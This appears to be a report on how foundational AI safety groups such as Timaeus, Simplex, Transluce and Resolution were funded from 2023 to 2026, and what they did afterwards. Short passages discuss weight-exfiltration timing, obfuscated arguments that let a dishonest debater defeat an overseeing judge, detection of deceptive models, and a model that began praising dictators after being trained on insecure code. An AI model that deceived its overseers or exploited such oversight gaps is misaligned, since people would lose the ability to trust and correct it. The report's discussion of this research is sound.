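Timaeus began in 2023 with about $145,000. In 2026 Resolution, the organisation it had merged into, obtained a grant worth up to $160 million. Between those dates, the foundational groups relied on small private gifts, a few large philanthropic grants, government projects and sales, and a wealthy organisation began hosting Simplex.

Three funders appear repeatedly in the public records. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly distributes money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, to fund. Manifund runs a website where anyone can donate to a project. It also gives experts, called regrantors, budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to hand out as they see fit, according to *Reviewing AI safety regranting*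 (Richardson 2025).

### Timaeus: from $145,000 to $2.5 million

In the summer of 2023 Hoogland and his colleagues posted a proposal on Manifund for a six-month project. They had applied to two funds, SFF and Lightspeed, but had no other money yet. They promised only to find out whether developmental interpretability was a viable research programme, which a small team could do. The budget included a fellowship for someone to assess whether the work might speed up AI development.

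Published figures for this first grant range from $142,000 to $145,000. The donation record on Hoogland's Manifund page explains most of the difference. It lists eight donations totalling $144,650, including one of $100,000. The last donation was $3,000, and without it the total is $141,650, close to the figure Timaeus gave at its launch.

| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Manifund regrantors and small donors | $144,650 |
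| Late 2023 | SFF | $455,000 |
| 2024–25 | Manifund donors | $80,680 |
| Second half of 2024 | SFF | $343,000 recommended |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy, two grants | $1,557,000 |
| 2025 | SFF | $276,000 recommended, of which $206,000 depended on matching gifts |

The 2023 SFF figure comes from Manifund, while Richardson puts it at $500,000. The next two SFF figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The grants in the table total about $2.86 million, 55% of it from Open Philanthropy. The table omits several funders, including AISI and the Long-Term Future Fund, whose individual amounts Timaeus did not publish in its funding requests.

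The records conflict only on the largest entry. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) lists two grants totalling $1,557,000, while Manifund reports that Timaeus received $2 million and $1.5 million from the same source in 2025. The $1.5 million may be those two grants and the $2 million a later award, but neither account confirms this.

When Timaeus launched, van Wingerden and colleagues planned to raise between $1 million and $5 million in the second quarter of 2024 if the research went well. Their first grants on that scale came from Open Philanthropy in January 2025. In the meantime, Hoogland's 2024 request for $670,000, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, raised $80,680, nearly all of it from two donors who gave $50,000 and $30,000. He reported in the request that Timaeus had enough money to last until 1 January 2025. SFF recommended $343,000 shortly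 before the Open Philanthropy grants arrived.

The request also shows that this kind of research was cheap. Over eight months, Timaeus planned to spend $500,000 on researchers and core and support staff, and $55,000 on computing. The rest of the request was for travel, the fiscal sponsor's costs and a reserve. By early 2025, Timaeus had about $2.5 million for the year and a team of eight, which it expected to grow to as many as 12. The two Open Philanthropy grants would have covered about 62% of that year's budget.

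### Donors who knew the founders

Four Manifund regrantors provided $143,200 of the initial funding. One of them, Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland on a training programme. Richardson argues that regranting works best in cases like this, because donors could easily find out that Hubinger was an expert, but only someone who had worked with Hoogland could judge what he would do with a grant.

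Knowing an applicant personally can also distort a funder's decision. Hubinger was already an adviser to Timaeus when it launched. In 2024 Adam Gleave, who runs the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, supported the $670,000 request and disclosed two small conflicts of interest. He advised Timaeus informally about once a month, and Hoogland rented space in FAR.AI's shared office, so growth at Timaeus might bring FAR.AI some revenue. Austin Chen of Manifund replied that regrantors may have such conflicts as long as they declare them.

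Gleave supported Timaeus mostly because of its people. He praised how quickly it had built a strong team and produced research, but said he did not understand singular learning theory well enough to judge whether the approach would work. He was sceptical of this type of theory because some earlier ones had been elegant without explaining much, such as the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network with a much simpler model. He expected Timaeus to notice if it reached a dead end and move to something else. His support is good evidence that the team was competent, but he asked readers not to treat it as evidence for the theory.

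The first grant probably let the team start sooner. Hoogland told Richardson that it brought the start forward by months. He was also "pretty sure" that public backing helped win money from SFF and others. Manifund (2025) also credits early public comments by Hubinger and another regrantor, Ryan Kidd. But Manifund was raising money for the same programme, and Richardson, who works there, thought Timaeus would probably have received its later grants anyway. Timaeus had applied to SFF before any regrantor paid.

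Other foundational work began with even smaller grants. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Joseph Bloom received $25,000 in July 2023 for six months of interpretability research, and the project Neuronpedia received $2,500. Bloom and Neuronpedia later produced widely used tools together, and in 2024 SFF recommended $133,000 for Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia. Manifund chose these examples from its successes, so they do not show how often a small grant leads to a larger one.

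### Near-term projects with AISI

In early 2025 Timaeus was working with AISI on two applications of singular learning theory, which offered government funders something more immediate than the theory itself. One was the unpublished project on memorised test answers. The other concerned weight exfiltration, the theft of a model's parameters. A thief who can smuggle out 10 megabytes a second would need about 28 hours to copy a one-terabyte model, but only seven if the thief could first compress it to a quarter of its size without ruining it. Knowing the theoretical limit on compression could therefore help defenders estimate how quickly a thief could work.

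Timaeus said it took on such projects to test its methods on real systems, teach its researchers things that would apply to future systems, and build the credibility needed to influence AI developers. It did not list funding as a reason, but Hoogland later named AISI among the funders that kept it operating, and AISI paid for the paper on compression.

The 2024 request had used a similar approach. Timaeus had partnered with the Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit that advises companies and governments, to study how easily someone could undo a model's safety training. The Gradient Institute shared the cost, and Timaeus expected the partnership to carry its findings to policymakers. A buyer with a practical problem can judge a result without first accepting the theory behind it. The buyer's problem takes up staff time, but Timaeus kept publishing on the basic theory, and the compression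 project drew on it directly.

### Simplex: small grants, then a host

In 2024 Simplex proposed hiring four researchers for a year. It had a seed donation from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. By the time Shai replied to a question on the proposal page, it also had commitments of $30,000 in speculation grants, which SFF's advisers can make before a funding round ends. SFF later recommended $74,000. At the salaries Timaeus budgeted that year, four researchers would have cost about $626,000, so SFF's recommendation would have covered roughly an eighth of that.

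SFF's figures also suggest that Simplex had mild support from several recommenders and strong support from none. Recommenders estimate how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant, and software uses these estimates to simulate how they would divide the money. In 2024 SFF added an artificial recommender that averaged everyone's estimates. Simplex received $69,000 of its $74,000 through this artificial recommender and the other $5,000 through the main panel.

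Simplex's early results included a fractal found inside a transformer and a hackathon in which eight teams worked on its ideas. These attracted attention but not enough money for a team. Astera, the foundation that now hosts Simplex, solved this by employing research staff itself. A small group with one committed host spends much less time writing funding applications, but it has few alternatives if the host's priorities change.

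### Transluce: donations and paying users

Transluce set out its finances in an appeal to donors in about December 2025. Transluce aimed to raise $11 million that year, including $2 million through Manifund, and reported that about 20% of its funding came from revenue it earned. If it raised the whole sum, its planned split would give these amounts (calculated from its percentages):

| Purpose | Share | Amount |
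|---|---|---|
| Existing research, including new engineers and ten times the computing budget | 60% | $6.6 million |
| Evaluating new models and urgent public risks | 15% | $1.65 million |
| Governance and public accountability | 10% | $1.1 million |
| New research, such as how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour in other situations | 10% | $1.1 million |
| Overheads | 5% | $0.55 million |

A quarter of the money would go to evaluations and governance. The largest item covers all of Transluce's existing research, including training models to explain themselves and software for reading agents' transcripts, so the split does not show how much foundational work donors would pay for.

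Revenue partly protects Transluce if donors lose interest. It works as a contractor for the European AI Office, though it does not say in its appeal to donors which of its other users pay. Transluce told donors that their gifts allow it to put the public interest first when that conflicts with commercial incentives. It hoped to turn its revenue into a sustainable business, which would strengthen those incentives.

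### LawZero and agent foundations

When LawZero launched in June 2025, it named its first donors, including the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn also funded Timaeus, so donors across the field overlap a good deal, despite their apparent variety.

Agent foundations researchers depended more heavily on Tallinn. In 2024, the year of Demski's appeal for funding, SFF recommended $103,000 for the research of Sam Eisenstat, now Demski's colleague at Resolution. In 2025 it recommended $593,000 for Eisenstat's programme, more than it recommended for METR. SFF also recommended $140,000 for CORAL, two grants totalling $244,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), and $258,000 for John Wentworth, an independent theorist.

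MIRI was the receiving charity for half of Eisenstat's 2025 grant money, although it had decided the year before not to sponsor its departing team as a group. Two MIRI leaders, Bourgon and Soares, were among the six main-panel recommenders in the 2025 round. That panel accounted for $251,000 of Eisenstat's total. SFF publishes figures by panel but not by person, so the figures do not show whether either man supported the grant.

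### Resolution's $160 million

Coefficient Giving committed a base of $108 million to Resolution, plus $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. According to Manifund, it is Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. The base alone is about 43 times Timaeus's 2025 budget and about three times the $34.33 million that SFF recommended for all its applicants in 2025.

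Resolution plans to spend the money mainly on people and computing, including AI systems that help with theory, but not on large training runs. It pays well above what universities and nonprofits normally offer, though it won't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. It also sets aside a small part of its base funding for shared services and grants for other people's alignment research.

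Manifund treats this grant as a return on its regrantors' early judgement. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divides by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. This gives a multiple of 53, which would turn the original $143,000 into $7.6 million. Crediting Timaeus with half of the $160 million would give a multiple of 133, while ignoring Resolution and using Timaeus's own 2025 budget would give about 4. All three multiples measure how much later donors were willing to give. They show that the regrantors anticipated other funders' choices, but not that the research they funded makes AI safer.

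### Did funders prefer evaluations?

In June 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,535,480 to help start Apollo Research, about a month after Apollo launched. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* (2024) lists another $2,178,700 in May 2024. Timaeus did not receive grants totalling about as much as Apollo's first until 15 months after its launch. Manifund's regrantors gave Apollo $335,000 in 2023, more than twice what they gave Timaeus. In January 2024, one of them gave $190,000 for a test of models' knowledge of dangerous subjects.

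By late October 2024, Open Philanthropy's database listed about $28 million in technical safety grants for the year, roughly 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Its funding for other technical safety work had fallen by about 80% since 2022. These figures come from a quick sorting of grants, mostly by name, and the database was incomplete. Many of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on testing language models, so the decision to invite those proposals explains much of the total.

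Apollo is also an imperfect example of an evaluator, because some of its funding was for work that resembled foundational research. Open Philanthropy described its first grant to Apollo as supporting interpretability and the detection of deceptive models, and its description of the next grant mentioned interpretability again.

SFF's recommendations give less support to the claim. The comparison depends mainly on whether Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI systems, counts as an evaluator. The totals in this table were calculated from SFF's lists:

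| Recipients | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Apollo | $455,000 | $548,000 (METR only) |
| The same, with Palisade | $1,041,000 | $1,681,000 |
| Timaeus, Simplex, Decode Research and agent foundations | $653,000 | $1,511,000 |

Evaluators received more from SFF than foundational groups in both 2024 and 2025, though only slightly more in 2025. Excluding Palisade, foundational groups received more in both years, and in 2025 they received nearly three times as much as METR. Neither kind of work was SFF's main interest. Foundational groups received 3.4% of the recommended total in 2024 and 4.4% in 2025. METR also gets large donations from other sources, so these figures are a poor guide to its whole budget.

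A funder may give little to theory because it dislikes theory, receives few good proposals, or has too few people to assess them. Favaloro, who works on technical grants at Open Philanthropy, blamed a shortage of grantmakers for the low level of technical funding over the previous year or two. When his team looked for opportunities it had missed, he said, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. He was building a new team and planned an open call. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025), a recommender in three SFF rounds, writes that he struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but that by 2025 many good ones had outgrown what the fund could support. Both accounts may be right, since SFF's applicants include policy groups, biosecurity projects and journalists, whereas Favaloro was discussing only technical research.

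Later funding calls, including AISI's Alignment Project and requests for proposals from Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, invited theorists to apply. An invitation is weaker evidence than a grant, because the funder can still reject every theorist who applies. The speed of the Resolution grant is stronger evidence that staff shortages had mattered. Coefficient Giving made a nine-figure commitment within six weeks of the first conversation, so it had evidently gained both the capacity and the willingness to act. Open Philanthropy did favour evaluations in 2023 and 2024, but the records fit a shortage of staff and proposals at least as well as a settled objection to theory.

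### Depending on one funder

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder. Simplex relies on Astera, and Jaan Tallinn provides much of the money for agent foundations. A sole funder can end an organisation by withdrawing its support, and it can influence research without giving instructions, because staff know whose approval they need.

Good Ventures has withdrawn suddenly from causes before. In *An update from Good Ventures*, published by Open Philanthropy, it announced that it would leave several smaller causes and would not, by default, enter new ones. Organisations working on the causes it left had to look elsewhere for money. But those causes made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and it planned to keep increasing its grants in its existing areas, including AI. The announcement is evidence that a funder's priorities can change quickly, but weaker evidence that AI safety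 funding is at risk.

Some groups have tried to avoid depending on one funder. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI names its five main supporters for 2025 and argues that having several funders protects research independence and helps an organisation survive changes in the funding environment. One of the five is Coefficient Giving, and another is a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. The announcement does not give the amount from each. One donor can still dominate a longer list, and adding donors can bring in money from the industry that a safety group may need to criticise.

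Resolution could argue that size and timing reduce the danger. For illustration, if it had 60 staff and each cost $500,000 a year, including computing, the base grant would last about three and a half years. That suggests it could work for some time without new approval, whereas Timaeus had only months of money left in 2024. The conditions on the other $52 million concern hiring and computing, and Resolution mentions none about particular theories or results. It also plans to seek larger sums from several sources once it has shown that partly automated research works.

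Resolution expects that the OpenAI Foundation and people who become rich from Anthropic's IPO may bring a great deal of money to AI safety. Resolution's founders stayed outside the AI companies partly to speak freely about obstacles to alignment. Donors whose wealth depends on those companies might not interfere, but an organisation that relied on them would be less independent than one funded by Good Ventures.

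Having more funders can also delay grants. Manifund describes "funder chicken", in which each donor waits for another to pay to save its own money. A commenter on Manifund's post recalled an SFF grantmaker writing that they were less likely to support a project if they thought Coefficient Giving would fund it. One proposed remedy is for the large funder to repay the small one. If a small donor gave $50,000 and a large funder later gave $500,000, the small donor would get $50,000 back from the second grant and could spend it on another new project.

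SFF tried matching pledges in 2025, partly to bring in new donors. It promised to match outside gifts at a set rate and gave applicants who accepted this arrangement a better chance in the evaluation. The only unconditional money METR and Timaeus received in that round equalled the speculation grants they already had, $120,000 for METR and $70,000 for Timaeus. They had to find other donors to get the rest. Matching spreads the risk but requires small research groups to do more fundraising.

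People worry most about Resolution's dependence on a single funder because the sum is so large, but the problem affects the whole field. Open Philanthropy or its successor supported Timaeus, Apollo, LawZero, FAR.AI and Resolution. When it had too few technical grantmakers, many groups were affected at once, and no funder of similar size could correct its judgement. Tallinn's money helped, but SFF's whole 2025 round was less than a third of Resolution's base grant.

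### What grant records leave out

Public databases list only the grants that were made, so they don't show how many theory groups applied or whether the unsuccessful ones were rejected for their subject, their plans or their staff. Open Philanthropy declines most of the opportunities it sees, for many different reasons, and warns that a refusal doesn't indicate which reason applied. Groups that gave up before applying are also missing from the records.

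SFF publishes recommendations, some of which may never become grants, and a matching pledge pays out only if other donors give, so published amounts may exceed what a nonprofit received. Grant databases also lag behind funding decisions. Labels such as "general support" and "operating expenses" do not show what the staff worked on, so it is hard to divide Apollo's grants between evaluation and interpretability.

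Support in kind is harder to trace than grants. Universities paid many of the people who worked on early Timaeus papers, including Murfet and doctoral students in Melbourne, so the group's first results cost much more than the $145,000 it started with. Astera's salaries for Simplex's staff, free access to models and AISI's research partnerships may not appear in a philanthropic database either. A group whose host pays its staff can therefore look less well funded in the records than one that has to apply for a grant for every post.

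## What the organisations did afterwards, 2025–2026

The three best-known groups have all changed form since they were founded. Timaeus merged into Resolution in 2026, Simplex's researchers became employees of the Astera Institute, and Transluce now presents itself mainly as a builder of tools for evaluating AI. A group can still study the same subject after changing form, so what its researchers work on now is a better test of whether its original research continues.

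### Timaeus becomes part of Resolution

Resolution's founders came from two teams that had already worked together. Hoogland, van Wingerden, Murfet and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. Irving came from AISI with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of its alignment team, which had run the £30 million Alignment Project. They based Resolution in Berkeley, California, with some researchers in London and Melbourne.

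They launched it in June 2026 as Sequent and soon renamed it Resolution, because a start-up was already called Sequent. Resolution says its name comes from the resolution algorithm, a standard way of finding proofs in logic, and from resolution of singularities, a technique in geometry for rewriting a shape with sharp points as a smooth one. Watanabe's learning theory depends on the geometric technique, so the name also suits what Timaeus brought to the merger.

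Resolution's founders aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff after two years, but they are hiring faster than that. In July, a listing for an operations post on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* described Resolution as "scaling to 60+ staff in six months", which would bring it to the middle of that range about a year and a half early. By early August it had found an office and was approaching 30 staff, according to its appeal for a chief operating officer, which Astral Codex Ten passed on in *Open Thread 445*. All the foundational nonprofits in the September 2025 staff count together had 38 FTEs.

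### Why the founders wanted one large organisation

Part of the founders' case was that one large organisation would raise the money for automated research more easily than several small ones. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant suggests they were right.

Small groups also struggle to afford security. AI companies keep some of their most capable models from general use for long periods, and may not share them with an outside group that cannot protect them. In some cases, other parties may also help decide who gets access. A security team of five would have been more than half the size of Timaeus in 2025, when it had eight staff, but only 6% of an organisation of 80.

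The founders also expect ideas from different areas to fill each other's gaps, and cite their own collaboration as an example. Timaeus studied when in training a developer could best intervene to change a model's behaviour, but its theory could not determine what that behaviour should be. The AISI team worked on scalable oversight, methods that let weaker judges supervise more capable AI systems. Developers can use these methods to decide which behaviour to reward, but the methods may fail unless someone understands which shortcuts a model is likely to learn. Resolution argues that separate groups would combine such ideas too slowly. If they exchanged results every six months and superintelligence arrived in three years, they would have time for about six exchanges.

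A large organisation can lose the focus of a small team, so the founders chose a federated structure. A handful of research directors each decide the direction, culture and hiring of their own area, and all report to Irving. The founders did not fix the list of areas in advance, because it depends on which directors join.

### Staying outside the AI companies

The founders stayed outside the AI companies to keep their staff from being drawn into urgent work on current models, and to be free to publicise bad news. The launch post warned that Resolution "might need to yell" if it found only obstacles to alignment. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Tom Reed, recorded on 29 June 2026, Irving said he had put this badly, because it sounded like a single alarm at the end. He wants Resolution to publish obstacles and partial successes all the time and to celebrate both equally. He pointed to complexity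 theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, where some of the most famous results show that whole families of methods cannot settle a central question. The revised version is more credible, because people who have raised a large sum to solve a problem would find it easier to publish each failure as it comes than to announce one day that they cannot solve it.

Irving also suggested that the companies do so little theory because experiments have worked for them for years, and each success makes it harder to try anything else. He said they used to be a bit dismissive of theory and now say they want it, but still don't do it. If one of them built a large theory team, the case for a separate organisation would be weaker.

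Resolution will still depend on the companies, because it wants access to their models and its results will matter only if they adopt them. A company that disliked Resolution's criticism could cut off its access. The chief operating officer it advertised for would have to build "stronger partnerships with frontier companies". Clark of Anthropic welcomed the launch and wrote that independence would let such organisations raise the alarm if the leading companies did something dangerous. His support is encouraging but does not commit Anthropic to anything.

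### Resolution's research so far

When van Wingerden and colleagues announced Timaeus in 2023, they expected to broaden their agenda over time, so joining an organisation with several agendas fits that plan. Singular learning theory now falls under learning theory, one of six areas that Irving listed in June. The others are scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas (the stable characters that models seem to adopt), agent foundations and philosophy. When Reed asked which technique would work in the end, Irving guessed some combination of personas, scalable oversight and an understanding of how models learn, the subject Timaeus had studied.

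One problem Irving wants to solve is that of obfuscated arguments. It came to light at OpenAI, where Beth Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems, in front of a judge who did not know the answers:

1. The dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument for a false answer.
2. The honest debater suspected a flaw but could not find it, and often the dishonest one did not know where it was either.
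3. The dishonest debater told the judge that if there were a flaw, the opponent would have pointed to it.

If an argument has 100 steps, one of them wrong, and the honest debater has time to check only five at random, the chance of finding the error is 5%. Barnes had found and fixed earlier flaws in the rules of debate, but her team got stuck on this problem. Irving thinks that any method in which AI systems help to supervise stronger ones may run into it, and he knows of no good solution. Work on this problem is foundational because a general result about when honest arguments can win would apply to many systems.

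He also wants a simple mathematical model of how companies train AI. In his sketch, a model learns from human text, generates new data, trains on that data and repeats the process. He hopes to reproduce strange effects seen in real systems, such as when a model that had learned to write insecure code also began to praise dictators. If the toy version showed the same effect, researchers could use it to compare training methods with little compute. Another idea is to train a small model along many branching paths, saving perhaps 1,000 copies, to map the points at which it turns towards good or bad behaviour. Timaeus did something similar when it divided training into stages.

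Resolution's newest addition is its philosophy programme. *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, a job advertisement from September 2026, lists questions such as what honesty means for a model, what would count as moral competence, and whether researchers should hand conceptual reasoning to AI systems at all. The last question is awkward for an organisation founded on automating research, and Resolution deserves credit for hiring people to work on it.

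These are mostly plans, since Resolution is only a few months old. They are closer to Timaeus's founding aim than to evaluation or policy work. The larger risk to that aim may be the amount of ordinary engineering that automation needs. The founders expect to write prompts for coding agents and build tools that let one company's model check another's work. They see this as a means to better theory, but a mathematician who spends a year on it will not produce any theory in that time.

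In August 2026 Irving debated MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky at a conference on alignment theory. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's objection applies to any organisation of this kind, however well it is structured or funded.

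### Transluce: from understanding to evaluation

Transluce has moved further from its starting point, at least in how it describes itself. In 2024 its founders wrote about training AI agents to study other AI systems and explain them to people. About a year later, in its appeal to donors, it called itself a laboratory working "to ensure that AI oversight scales with AI capabilities" and named evaluators, companies, governments and civil society as the users of its tools. It now tells job applicants that it is building the "public tech stack for AI evaluation and oversight".

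Transluce also set up the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of researchers who agree on shared standards for independent testing. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum levels of access, transparency and independence for outside evaluations. Without such a standard, a company could give a tester two days with a model and then advertise the result as an independent safety check. Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, previously led AISI's American government counterpart. The organisation also advises policymakers, insurers and businesses, and works as a contractor to the European AI Office. It therefore helps set the rules for a kind of work that it also does for clients. Professions often write their own standards, but this is a reason to want evaluators from other organisations in the forum.

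The child safety and mental health post gives the clearest picture of the applied work. The successful candidate will study how chatbots and AI companions affect vulnerable users. The work described in the advertisement has roughly these steps:

1. A model plays the part of a user, for example someone in distress, and talks to the chatbot.
2. A second model scores the chatbot's replies against written criteria.
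3. Clinicians and other specialists check that the criteria measure what matters.
4. Studies with real people help to show whether the evaluation is sound.

Candidates must be able to modify existing evaluation software but do not have to build any from scratch. The results may be valuable to families, but much of the job is adapting Transluce's methods to a new subject, so this report counts it as evaluation work.

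Transluce argues that all of this work continues its founding aim, which it sums up as using AI to understand AI, in public. On this view, the purpose of understanding AI is to evaluate it, since independent evaluators can use Transluce's tools to hold companies to account. The founding letter, which calls for an industry standard, gives this argument some support.

Transluce was still developing new ways to read models' internal activity in late 2025. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind praised it for recognising that the research behind its concept decoders was important and pursuing it. But Transluce also used investigators trained with the propensity bound to audit an open model for behaviours that policy experts had chosen, and its main publication of mid-2026, WeirdChat, is a catalogue of behaviours. Transluce has continued its research on methods, increasingly to improve evaluations. It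 has kept to its original purpose of public oversight more fully than to foundational research.

The fine-tuning research that Transluce proposed to donors concerns the same kind of effect that Irving hopes to model mathematically. Transluce also hoped to study failures that arise when several AI systems interact.

### Simplex becomes a team at Astera

Simplex began as a group looking for grants. By mid-2026 it was a team inside Astera, with a second team in London, and was still researching the same subject.

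Almost all the projects in the advertisement are foundational. The most important is an attempt to find belief-state geometry in large language models without knowing in advance what to look for, which Simplex had not managed when its evidence came from synthetic data. Others concern how networks generalise to unfamiliar situations and whether the same mathematics describes activity in real brains. Simplex also says it has an entire team looking for where its own theory fails. Few small research groups have such a team, though so far the only evidence for this one is Simplex's own description.

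Simplex researchers have also extended the theory to explain why language models predict better as they read more of a text. If the training data come from several sources, a model has to work out which source it is reading as well as the source's hidden state. Simplex says this makes the error fall as a power law, so that each doubling of the text cuts the error by a constant proportion. It also says the theory explains why induction heads appear, which Timaeus studied in models during training.

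The move's implications for safety are harder to judge. Simplex could drift towards a general science of intelligence, because safety is only one part of Astera's programme. But Simplex's founders were interested in brains before Astera hired anyone for them, so the project on brain data is weak evidence that Astera is steering the research.

### Competition for senior researchers

Resolution raised the main objection to its own size when it launched. Donors already had trouble finding experienced researchers to lead new groups, and Resolution would be trying to hire the same people. Advertised salaries make the concern more concrete:

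| Post | Advertised salary |
|---|---|
| Simplex, research scientist | $140,000–200,000 |
| Resolution, research scientist at the lowest level | $236,000 |
| Transluce, researcher on child safety and mental health | $250,000–500,000 |
| Resolution, research scientist at the highest level | $930,000 |

Resolution's lowest research scientist salary is above the top of Simplex's range, and Simplex's American office is in the town next to Berkeley. The comparison is imperfect because Simplex is also hiring senior scientists, whose pay may be higher. Resolution needs to pay high salaries to compete with AI companies for staff, but small nonprofits have to compete with both.

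Resolution's first recruits came mostly from within the field, from Timaeus, AISI and then five agent foundations researchers, including former members of MIRI's team. The move was clearly an improvement for some of them, since Demski had been out of work and looking for grants in 2024. AISI may have lost more, because its chief scientist, Irving, and at least two other researchers left for Resolution, and Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI finds junior researchers much easier to hire than senior ones. He said he left for family reasons. In the same interview he argued that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or nonprofits, where there are fewer people and each can do more. The field will gain researchers if Resolution recruits from the companies or persuades university mathematicians and physicists to take up alignment.

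Resolution has several answers to the objection. At launch it said it might make grants to other groups, would speak up for smaller ones with funders, and would publish quickly and openly by default. It has since set aside a small part of its funding for such grants, though Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* doesn't give the amount. Grants will help small groups pay their staff but cannot supply the experienced people Resolution identifies as the bottleneck.

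Training more researchers would address the shortage directly. The founders did not plan to hire people who still needed substantial mentoring, and admitted this might leave fewer openings for researchers early in their careers. They hoped partner organisations would do the training. Gillen now says the agent foundations team will take on interns and junior researchers later. But training takes years, and the founders think there may be only two or three years left.

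Resolution would also like to share its automation tools with other nonprofits, but this promise is in tension with the reason for building a large organisation. A company that lends it a restricted model will want strict limits on who can use the systems around that model. The founders say it is unclear how to reconcile the two.

### The range of ideas

If one organisation employs many of the field's theorists, they may come to think alike. Resolution's federated structure is meant to prevent this, and there is some sign that it works. Gillen wrote that his team does not want its joining to be "a moral or technical endorsement" of everything else at Resolution. He had worried that the work on automation might speed up AI in general, but his best guess is that Resolution will avoid research that does so. Resolution plans to publish some of the discussions on the subject, which should help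 outsiders judge how much disagreement it tolerates.

Reed asked Irving whether he would put everything into one line of research if superintelligence seemed close and that line looked best. Irving said no, because extra computing brings diminishing returns to any one project and because he expects people to disagree about timelines until the last week. He also thinks researchers who fear losing their jobs overnight will do worse work. These are good reasons to keep several projects going, but all the directors report to him, so the range of ideas will depend partly on whether he keeps to that view under pressure.

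New groups outside Resolution offer some protection. Researchers from cryptography and other fields founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), an independent nonprofit. RESI aims to define safety properties precisely, build mechanisms with guarantees that people can analyse before deployment, and find out whether those guarantees hold when developers combine several systems. It also expects to work on policy and regulation. Resolution also hopes for mathematical guarantees, but RESI's founders learned their methods in a different field.
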